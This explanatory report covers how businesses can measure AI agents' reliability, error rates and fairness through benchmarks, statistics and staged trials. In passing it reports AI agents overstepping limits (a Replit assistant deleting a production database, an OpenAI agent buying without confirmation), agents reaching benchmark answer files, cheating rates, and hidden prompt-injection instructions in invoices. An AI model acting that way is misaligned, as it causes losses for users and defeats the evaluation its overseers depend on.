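Across all 15 models, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced, although both were more accurate.

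The comparison between accuracy and reliability depends partly on the scales. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.76 for outcome consistency, mostly because it failed the same tasks every time, which left later models little room to improve. It also got a perfect score for prompt robustness because it had little accuracy to lose. If we measure progress by how much the shortfall from a perfect score shrank, the accuracy and reliability trends on τ-bench look more alike. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, the failure rate fell by 74% and the reliability shortfall fell by 63%. The evidence that reliability lags is therefore stronger on GAIA, where even the newest models made no progress.

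Consistency lagged. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but take them in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can find more ways to solve a task. Consistency also depended heavily on the task. GPT-5.5, for example, has a combined consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model.

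Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but could fail when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Some models had the largest drops on GAIA, where a small misunderstanding at the start can lead an agent to search for the wrong thing. GPT-5.2 also lost about 13% of its accuracy on τ-bench when the wording changed.

Calibration improved clearly, especially in Anthropic's models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Many recent agents can therefore estimate fairly well how often they succeed but cannot pick out the tasks they will fail.

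Part of the rise in Brier scores reflects higher accuracy. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844, but it would have scored 0.837 by stating its average success rate, 79.5%, for every task. GPT-5.2 scored 0.69, which is lower than the 0.76 it would have scored by always stating its average. A company that already knows an agent's average success rate may therefore learn very little from the confidence the agent states for each decision.

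Newer models broke far fewer rules than older ones. For every model, the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund. Few violations were severe, but an invoice agent works entirely on the kind of task where the tested agents erred most. The rise from 5.1% to 6.4% between the two OpenAI models means little because it amounts to fewer than two extra violations in 130 runs.

### Results from newer models

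The Princeton scores cover models available up to May 2026, and some later ones look much more consistent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested each agent 20 times on each of 507 business tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. A run counted as a success only if the agent made every required change to the company's records and no others.

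| Model | Average success | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in some runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 44 | 386 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 70 | 215 | 222 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 16 | 411 | 80 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

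GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, are real examples of the steady and the erratic agent. Their average success rates differ by less than a percentage point, but GPT-6 Astra got the same result in all 20 runs on 75% of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 20%. A company could list the tasks that GPT-6 Astra consistently completes and give it only those, but Kimi-K3 would succeed at most tasks on some runs and fail on others.

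The results for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also weaken the Princeton finding that consistency lags. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, average success rose by 12 points, while the number of tasks the model passed every time grew more than fivefold. For Kimi's models, average success rose by 20 points between versions, but the share of tasks on which they always got the same result hardly changed. Consistency seems to depend on how a developer builds and trains a model, not just on its accuracy.

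These runs weren't exact repetitions, because an AI model played the customer and its wording varied a little each time. That makes the test more realistic for customer service, but some of the inconsistency may come from the simulated customer. The customer was also always cooperative, unlike many real ones. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after the agent had taken valid actions, so a company can't assume a run succeeded because it finished without an error message.

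Tests of software agents show a similar trade-off between consistency and range. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of engineering tasks in unfamiliar code, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 9. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. A team that can check several attempts and keep the best would prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while a team that must rely on one attempt might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

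The same benchmark shows that a stable average can hide inconsistent results on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied more between runs of the full benchmark than any other model's, but its total score varied the least because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others. A company that tests an invoice agent twice and gets 90% both times should still check whether the same invoices failed.

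A single recorded success can be luck. When *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions, the score changed on 18% of them for the most consistent model and on 46% for the least consistent, Anthropic's Sonnet. In a set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once in five runs but only 12 in all five. Repeated runs tended to do worse on tasks where the original benchmark had recorded a success. A vendor's demonstration has the same weakness, because the vendor picks which run to show.

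### Whether enough accuracy would make reliability redundant

One objection to measuring more than accuracy is that an agent that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, and could truthfully state 100% confidence every time. So perhaps companies should wait for more accurate agents. The math gives this some support, since an agent that is right 99% of the time can't score below 0.96 on outcome consistency, and at 99.9% the minimum is 0.996.

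Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability would be redundant at perfect accuracy, but say that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that harder tasks keep replacing the ones agents have mastered. When agents are imperfect, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 do. In the blog post *New Paper*, three of the researchers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, estimate that reliability would stop mattering in high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

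Those figures are a judgement, not a measured threshold. Under the expected-loss test, the accuracy a company needs depends on the cost of an error.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenAI agents near the top of their benchmark, running them repeatedly on tasks that involve reproducing the results of scientific papers. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, which fits the objection, although five agents are a small sample. However, the agents succeeded in 93% of runs but stated an average confidence of 32%, and no agent's stated confidence distinguished its successes from its failures better than chance. Their confidence fell when they hit tool errors, but those errors were unrelated to whether they succeeded.

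On τ-bench, the usual problem was the opposite, severe overconfidence. A company therefore can't expect a correction from a published test, such as "subtract 20 points from the agent's stated confidence", to work on invoices.

The blog post also concedes that the slow progress may speed up. If reliability kept rising at the same rate, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. The researchers consider this unlikely because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. The newer results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 suggest that at least one part of reliability can improve quickly.

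Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Marketing staff who ask for ten slogans don't want the same ten every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree and suggest that users drop or reweight metrics to suit the job. A payments team might not care whether the agent reads the invoice or the purchase order first, but it should care that the agent checks the delivery note before paying.

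### What the scores leave out

Two benchmarks cover only a small part of business work, and results on one kind of task often don't carry over to another. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of retail runs but only 8% of car insurance runs.

The Princeton group also used only one agent design for each benchmark. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The scaffold can matter as much as the model. In tests by Nadgir and colleagues, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95% of tasks with one scaffold and 51% with another. A reliability score for GPT-5.5 is therefore weak evidence of the reliability of a vendor's product that uses it.

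The safety scores depend on an AI model's judgement, which can miss violations or report false ones. Li and colleagues checked AI judges on a different question, whether simulated customers had made up facts. Two human reviewers agreed with the judges on all 60 sampled messages that the judges had cleared, but on only about half of the 60 that they had flagged. If judges of agents' violations behave the same way, the true violation rates are lower than the reported ones. A company should have people review a sample of both cleared and flagged cases.

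Mistakes in testing can also change the results. An early version of the Princeton study gave any task with mixed results a consistency score of 0, even if the agent succeeded in four runs out of five. Readers spotted the error, and the same agent would now score 0.36. The Princeton researchers also found that agents could reach the answers to GAIA questions, either in a file on the test computer or on websites that host copies, and blocked both routes. A test on old invoices could have the same problem if the agent can open the ledger that shows how the clerks settled them.

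The tests cover ordinary variation and accidental faults, but not deliberate attacks. A high robustness score does not show that an agent would ignore instructions a supplier had hidden in an invoice.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given early warning of several real failures, including an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. This is plausible, since repeated tests in which the agent could take a forbidden action might well have exposed both problems. But the researchers matched the metrics to the failures after they had happened, and nobody has yet shown that companies that use these metrics have fewer incidents.

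### Running the tests on a company's own cases

A company can measure most of this without a public benchmark. The food manufacturer could take 200 old disputes with known answers, set up a copy of its payment system in which no money moves, and run the agent five times on each dispute. It could then rerun the disputes with reworded emails, new date formats in the delivery notes and a warehouse database that sometimes fails to respond. Someone should check that each rewording keeps the facts, because leaving out the second delivery note, for example, would create a different dispute.

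Five runs per task are enough to reveal large inconsistencies, but they slightly inflate an agent's score. The erratic agent, whose true score is 0.64, would average about 0.71 in five-run tests because it would pass some tasks all five times by luck. Running 200 disputes five times each also provides less evidence about the agent's error rate than running 1,000 different disputes once each.

The company should use the results to set the written conditions. For the invoice agent, it might require that no dispute gets both correct and wrong payments across the five runs, that rewording raises the error rate by no more than a set amount, and that the agent always retries or passes the case to a clerk when a tool fails. It can tolerate more variation in the cost of each run, since a few extra dollars matter little next to an $8,000 error. The limits could be looser if the agent only drafted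 recommendations that a clerk actually checked. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant, but that a company shouldn't let it act alone.

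## How many correct decisions are enough

To learn how often an agent makes a rare and expensive mistake, a company needs many different cases, not repeated runs of the same ones. IDC gives an invented but realistic example of a message from an invoice agent. In 90 days, the agent processed 1,240 invoice exceptions, which are invoices that need attention before payment. Staff modified 15 of its results, all by small amounts. The message includes a proposal to let the agent handle routine exceptions alone.

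The small corrections matter little. Critical errors, such as a large payment to a stranger, are more dangerous, and the reviewers found none.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the agent makes a critical error in a share p of cases, and that each case is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n cases without a critical error is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

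(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,240 cases without an error, p is about 0.24%. If the true error rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no errors in 1,240 cases would be less than one in twenty.

A spotless record of this size can't rule out a large loss. At the pace in IDC's example, the agent would handle about 5,000 exceptions a year, and 0.24% of those is 12 critical errors. At 20,000 exceptions a year, the figure would be 48. The real number could be zero, but 48 errors at $50,000 each would cost $2.4 million, while the saving of $18 per case from the earlier example would bring in only $360,000.

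One failure in the record raises the number of decisions needed to show a given low failure rate by more than half, because the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.74. With two failures it becomes 6.30, which more than doubles the number needed.

| Rate the company wants to stay below | Cases needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures | Time needed with no failures, at 5,000 cases a year |
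|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 | 3 weeks |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 | 1,260 | 6 weeks |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 7 months |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 | 6 years |

A test with the minimum number of cases will also reject many good agents. An agent that errs in 0.2% of cases is well within a limit of 0.5%, but it would get through 600 cases without an error only 30% of the time. If the company used 3,000 cases, it could allow eight errors and still be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.5%. The same agent would then pass 85% of the time. (These figures use a one-sided bound. A two-sided 95% interval, which also sets a lower limit on the rate, needs about 740 clean cases instead of 600.)

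The expected-loss test can supply the number of transactions that IDC leaves open. Dividing 3 by the highest AI error rate that passes the test gives the approximate number of clean cases a company needs:

n = 3 / (e_H + (r − m)/L)

As before, a clerk costs $20 per case and monitoring the AI costs $2.

| Cost per critical error | Clerks' rate of critical errors | Highest acceptable AI rate | Clean cases needed |
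|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 0.4% | 0.625% | 480 |
| $50,000 | 0.4% | 0.436% | 690 |
| $50,000 | 0.01% | 0.046% | 6,500 |
| $5 million | 0.01% | 0.0104% | 29,000 |

The record of 1,240 cases is long enough for the first two rows but far too short for the others. The agent can quickly show that it is better than careless clerks, but if the clerks make a critical error only once in 10,000 cases, the company may need years of evidence.

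### Why the true error rate may be higher

Invoices are clustered by supplier, so their results may not be independent. Suppose the 1,240 exceptions came from 40 suppliers with 31 each. If the agent always treats a supplier's invoices alike, the company has only 40 independent observations, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 7.5% instead of 0.24%. Most records fall between these extremes. A record of n cases, with m per supplier and a correlation of ρ between results for the same supplier, is equivalent to n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent cases. If ρ is 0.1, that is 310 cases, and the bound is about 1%.

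Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined the same problem for a nuclear plant's safety system. They found that assuming independence can make reliability claims "extremely optimistic", because software may be very likely to pass a long test even when its failure rate is too high. Pan and colleagues saw a milder effect in their driverless-car data. The monthly counts of Waymo's cars leaving autonomous mode had about twice the variance expected if the events were independent. Waymo's rate had seemed to be falling slightly, but Pan and colleagues couldn't distinguish the fall from zero once they allowed for the extra variance.

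Some kinds of case may not appear in the record. A kind that makes up 1 in 2,000 exceptions has a 54% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,240, but a company with 20,000 exceptions a year will meet about ten such cases annually. The Good-Turing method (1953) gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next exception will bring a new kind of failure. It divides the number of kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once by the number of cases. If the agent's 15 small errors were of six kinds, four of which had appeared only once, that chance would be about 4/1,240, or 1 in 310.

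*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a rule for when to stop testing. The method calculates an upper limit on the chance of an unseen kind of failure, and testers stop when that limit falls below a level they chose beforehand. On records of real coding agents, it gave tighter limits than a simpler method based on Good-Turing. The limit doesn't account for how much a new kind of failure would cost.

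The reviewers may also have missed critical errors. If they catch a share d of them, the bound rises to 3/(n × d). If they catch half, the bound allows 97 critical errors in 20,000 cases instead of 48, and if they catch a tenth, it allows about 480. A company that has planted known errors to test its reviewers can use the share they caught as d.

The definition of a critical error makes a similar difference. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to estimate expected failures, and repeats the calculation under strict, medium and broad definitions of failure. If the invoice team counted all 15 modifications as failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.9%, or about 370 failures a year in 20,000 cases.

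A team that restarts its count after every critical error can get a clean record by waiting for one. Suppose an agent makes critical errors in 0.24% of cases. Each count has only a 5% chance of reaching 1,240 cases, but the chance that at least one of 14 counts does is 51%. A readiness message like IDC's carries this risk if the software sends it whenever the previous 90 days look good.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of cases before the test begins. A team that wants to look at the results as they arrive can instead use a confidence sequence, as *AV-AIVAT* (2026) does to evaluate game-playing agents. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each case, with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true value. The team can then stop whenever it likes, but the intervals are usually wider than they would be with a fixed number of cases.

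Model updates limit how much evidence a company can collect about each version. If a vendor replaces the model every three months, an agent that handles 5,000 exceptions a year will handle only about 1,250 with each version. Even with no critical errors, the upper bound on that version's critical error rate will not fall much below 0.24%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 before each replacement, the company would need 120,000 exceptions a year.

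The company can carry over some of the old evidence if it has good reason to think the new version behaves like the old one. Rerunning old cases is a sensible way to check this, but it won't reveal a new fault in a kind of case the company has never recorded. A contract that lets the company keep the same version for a year would give it four times as many cases per version.

### The limits of testing

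Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. For systems such as aircraft controls, the most commonly quoted requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that testing alone could not show that complex software met this requirement.

Suppose somebody has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. By their calculation, the chance that it will run for another t hours without one is:

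t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of another failure-free run of the same length is therefore 50%. A tester would have to watch a program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting another billion. Counting cases instead of hours, if a system has handled 1,240 exceptions without a critical error, the chance that it will handle the next 20,000 without one is only 5.8%. The figure is low partly because the calculation initially treats high error rates as being as likely as low ones. A tester who starts with a more favourable assumption has to base it on something other than the test.

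Fixing each error as it appears helps less and less, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, raising the average time between failures by a factor of 3.6 took nearly 12 times as much total testing. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the team can't delete the old failure from the record and still count the correct decisions made before the repair.

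They also found that evidence about how a developer works adds only a little. If all ten of a vendor's previous agents met a standard and we know nothing else, the estimated chance that the next one will meet it is 11/12. That leaves about an 8% chance that it won't, which is far too high when one failure could bankrupt the buyer.

A second agent that checks the first one may help less than it seems. Suppose each is wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1 case in 10,000. But if all the errors fall on the hardest tenth of invoices, where each agent is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong in 1 case in 1,000, even if neither influences the other. Littlewood and Strigini cited experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict, and *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows that independence also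 fails for combined AI agents.

Littlewood and Strigini stressed in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford. Cheap computing has made very large simulated tests possible, but mistakes in the tests then matter more. For example, if a company runs an agent on 100,000 simulated disputes and the answer key is wrong for 1 in 1,000 of them, the results can't establish an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

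Their argument is strongest for decisions where a single error is disastrous. A company that needs an error rate below 0.5% can reasonably hope to show it by testing.

### Ways to manage with fewer cases

A company often knows something about a system before the trial, and Bayes' rule can combine that knowledge with the results. In the simplest version for rare errors, prior evidence counts as extra clean cases. If the finance director counts the agent's history elsewhere as 10,000 clean cases, the bound after 1,240 more is 3/11,240, or 0.027%. An auditor who counts it as only 1,000 gets 0.13%. The bounds differ only because of these prior judgments, so the director should have to explain where the 10,000 came from. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs are, which makes it hard to say how much one program's record should count when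 judging another.

Testing extra hard cases can also save time. Suppose 2% of exceptions arrive with new bank details for the supplier, and staff believe these carry most of the risk of paying a stranger. A random sample would need 75,000 exceptions to include 1,500 of these cases, but the company could collect old ones and construct the rest. If the agent handles all 1,500 without a critical error, the upper bound on its critical error rate for these cases is 0.2%. Since they make up only 2% of exceptions, they add at most 0.004% to the overall rate, or one error in 25,000 exceptions.

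The company still needs separate evidence about the other 98%. Pan and colleagues recommend testing ordinary conditions first and then concentrating on dangerous ones, for example by adding errors to the data or making tools fail. This works well only when the company knows which conditions are dangerous. An engineer who has loaded a bridge with 40 tonnes can be confident that it will hold 20, but an agent that handles a forged invoice may still fail on an ordinary one. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about software in general, which usually has no equivalent of load.

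Often the best option is to reduce how reliable the system needs to be. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time of the 1993 paper, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also relied on separate safety mechanisms. A business can get a similar benefit from a payment cap. In the table above, a company whose clerks made a critical error once in 10,000 cases needed 29,000 clean cases when an error cost $5 million. If a cap reduces that cost to $8,000, the highest acceptable AI error rate rises to 0.235% and the number of clean cases needed falls to about 1,280, close to the size of IDC's record.

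### Waymo's record

Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is a very large body of evidence. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, those rates amount to about 180 injury crashes for Waymo and more than 1,000 for human drivers. Waymo publishes the data behind the comparison.

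Independent researchers reached a similar result with less data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. Estimates for individual cities varied more. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, the rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 4% higher than for human drivers. Similarly, a company with a large number of recorded decisions can still know little about how its AI system performs at one branch or with one kind of customer.

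Waymo says its 271 million miles are too few to compare fatal crashes. Its figures also combine every software release, so they can't show that the newest version is as safe as the average. Waymo assesses each release separately before putting it on the road.

The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo has driven relatively little on freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several had driven into an active construction zone and another had tried to pass police cars holding back traffic. According to Waymo, the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so a count of crashes would have missed them even if it had included freeways. The cars also share software, and in June Waymo had recalled nearly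 3,900 of them over a fault that could make them enter closed freeway construction zones (Claims Journal, *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026).

Few companies could collect comparable evidence about one type of decision. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, while a manufacturer with 5,000 invoice exceptions a year would take 200 years to handle a million. Injury crashes are also hard to overlook, and American rules require companies to report crashes involving self-driving vehicles, but nobody has to report overpaying a supplier. Waymo can compare itself with human drivers because governments already record crashes and estimate how far people drive, whereas most companies have never measured how often their clerks make mistakes. IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates even for other driverless-car companies, because they don't publish their mileage.

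A software vendor could collect more cases by pooling its customers' records. If 200 companies each sent 5,000 exceptions a year through the same agent, the vendor would have a million cases a year. But the pooled results may not apply to a customer that has unusual suppliers, gives the agent wider permissions or has staff who catch fewer errors. A buyer could still use the pooled record as prior evidence if the vendor discloses how many cases it covers, which version of the agent handled them and how the results were checked.

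## Trying the system beside human decision-makers

An AI system's track record shows how often it fails. Before handing over a decision, a company also needs to know how often its staff would have failed on the same cases. It can find out through four stages of testing that gradually give the AI more power to do harm.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay: the AI decides old cases | Obvious weaknesses, and errors on any kind of case the company has on file | How the AI handles new kinds of case | It misses the written error limit or attempts a prohibited action |
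| Shadow trial: the AI decides new cases, but only the staff's decisions take effect | How its errors compare with the staff's on current work | How customers and suppliers react to its decisions | Its errors cost more than the conditions allow, overall or for one group |
| Randomised pilot: the AI decides a small random share of cases | Effects on money, complaints and the people concerned | Rare disasters, and effects that appear only at scale | It breaks a safety rule, exceeds a loss limit or clearly does worse than staff |
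| Staged rollout: the share grows in steps | Whether the results hold across more sites, staff and cases | Whether they will hold after the next change in the model or the market | Results at the newest stage are worse than among cases that staff still decide |

If a team repairs a system that failed one of these stages, it should also repeat the earlier ones.

### Replay and shadow trials

Replaying old cases takes few resources and harms nobody, but the recorded answers are usually the clerks' original decisions, so an agent that repeated all their mistakes would get a perfect score. Experts should therefore decide a sample of the cases again from the original documents.

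An agent may also look for information that nobody collected. If it emails the warehouse about a second truck during a replay, no one will answer, and a simulated reply may be wrong. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ordinary ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often it would misbehave after release. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts on the same categories.

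The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for one form of cheating, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the live product, such as tools that behaved differently. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A company that replays invoices should therefore put at least as much effort into copying its payment system accurately as into collecting old cases.

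In a shadow trial, the agent works with live data, and the clerks can still ring the warehouse. The clerks must not see the agent's answers, or the company will be measuring how far they follow the agent. The trial can't show what the agent's decisions would have caused. If the agent would have refused a payment that a clerk made, nobody learns whether the supplier would have stopped deliveries.

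Amsterdam's model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate shows why a trial without consequences isn't enough. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city first ran the model on about a year of recent applications and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no effect on the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. The city adjusted the weights in the training data, and most of that gap disappeared.

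From June to August 2023 the city used the adjusted model on all incoming applications. Now the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem. The city shelved the pilot that November. Because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, nobody could compare the two over the same months. The city could have made that comparison by leaving a random half of the applications to the caseworkers.

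### Randomised pilots and wider use

In a randomised pilot, a computer assigns cases at random to the AI or to people. If managers choose instead, they will probably send the AI the easy ones. Cases that the AI passes to a person must still count as part of the AI's group. Otherwise the hardest cases move into the human group, and the AI looks better the more often it passes cases on.

The company also has to decide whether to randomise by invoice, supplier or clerk. Randomising by invoice gives the most information per case, but one supplier might get two different answers to identical claims. Randomising by supplier avoids this, although it takes more cases because results for one supplier tend to be alike. Randomising by clerk makes sense when the AI may change how clerks do the rest of their work.

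Some problems won't appear in a small pilot. Suppliers have little reason to learn how to fool an agent that handles one dispute in twenty, but they may learn once it handles all of them. So the agent's share of disputes should grow in steps, perhaps from 5% to 20% to 50%, with each step lasting long enough for complaints and corrections to arrive. If the company has several branches, it can randomize the order in which they adopt the system and use the branches still waiting as a comparison. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists it as a trial design, and also considers whether studies measure how effects change as people gain experience with an algorithm. That matters because a branch's results in its first month with an agent may be quite different from those in its twelfth.

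### Making the comparison fair

The experts who judge the decisions should not know whether a person or the AI made each one. Removing names isn't enough if the writing style reveals the source, as when the AI writes four paragraphs and the clerk writes "OK, short delivery", so somebody should first put both decisions into the same form. Customers can be kept unaware too, at least in an experiment with volunteers. In *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, a registered customer-service trial, students bring prepared problems to human and AI agents without knowing which is which.

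When the real outcome will eventually be known, the company should wait for it. A bank can see whether a borrower repaid, and that is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the application. For invoices, the warehouse's stock count may show within a week whether the decision was right.

People and the AI also need the same task. For *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test on insurance claims, researchers gave six models and a group of human evaluators the same claims and the same steps to work through, from individual policy rules to whether the claim was payable and for how much. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. It also proposes recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, but that would be the wrong baseline for a business, which needs to know how its own clerks perform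 on a normal day, with their phones and usual workload.

Clerks may take more care when they know management is comparing them with a machine. An auditor can check for this by reviewing a random sample of decisions from the months before management announced the trial.

Experts make mistakes too, and two of them may read the same contract differently. The company should have at least two experts judge some cases separately and report how often they disagree. If they disagree on 5% of cases, a difference of half a percentage point between the clerks and the AI could depend on which experts judged the cases.

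### How many cases the comparison needs

Suppose clerks make errors in 2% of cases and the AI in 1.5%. The number of cases needed in each group, or arm, is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of finding a difference when there isn't one. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. For error rates of 2% and 1.5%, n is about 10,800 cases per arm, or 21,600 in total.

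| Clerks' error rate | AI's error rate | Cases in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,140 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,320 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 0.4% | 0.2% | 11,700 |

A company with 20,000 invoice exceptions a year would need about 13 months to collect 10,800 decisions each from the AI and from people if it split the cases evenly. If it gave the AI only 5% of the cases, collecting the AI's 10,800 decisions would take almost 11 years. A small pilot is therefore useful for catching gross failures, but it can't show which of two good decision-makers is slightly better.

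The trial needs even more cases if the experts make mistakes. If they miss a tenth of the real errors and wrongly mark 1% of correct decisions as errors, each arm needs about 19,800 cases instead of 10,800.

A shadow trial needs fewer cases because the clerk and the AI decide the same ones, and only their disagreements affect the difference in their accuracy. Suppose half of the AI's errors are on cases that the clerk also gets wrong. The clerk and the AI then disagree on 2% of cases, and about 6,300 cases are enough in total. If each case has only two possible answers, the experts need to settle only about 126 disagreements to find out who is better. They should also check a random sample of the agreements to find errors that the clerk and the AI share.

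Teams often misread "no significant difference" in a small trial as evidence that the AI is as accurate as the clerks. If the AI errs in 3% of cases and the clerks in 2%, a trial with 1,000 cases in each arm would fail to detect the difference about 70% of the time. The company should instead use the expected-loss test to work out how much higher the AI's error rate can acceptably be, and write that margin down before the trial. If clerks err in 0.4% of cases and the highest acceptable AI rate is 0.625%, the margin is 0.225 percentage points. The company should hand over the decision only if the whole confidence interval for the AI's error rate minus the clerks' lies below the margin.

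### Errors in each affected group

The gap between two groups can look very different depending on how the company counts errors. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for Amsterdam's original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
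| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but by the last, a flag was more likely to be a mistake if the applicant was Dutch. The city tried to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is defensible, but a company should choose its own measure before it sees the results, based on the harm involved. For loans, the most relevant figure may be how often the lender refuses people who would have repaid, although the lender can learn this only by lending to some people it would normally reject.

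The staff's decisions need the same analysis as the model's. Amsterdam's caseworkers were also biased, but in a different way from the original model. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones. Introducing the model would have moved the burden from one group to another, and nobody would have noticed this by examining the model alone.

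Comparing default rates can also mislead. Suppose a lender correctly estimates everyone's risk of default and approves all applicants whose risk is below 10%. If the approved men have an average risk of 8% and the approved women 4%, the men will default twice as often, even though the lender applied the same rule to everyone. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing the lender's returns. It audits 79,251 personal loans from 2019 on an American platform where software decided both approval and pricing. If the software priced risk correctly, each group's loans should have been about equally profitable.

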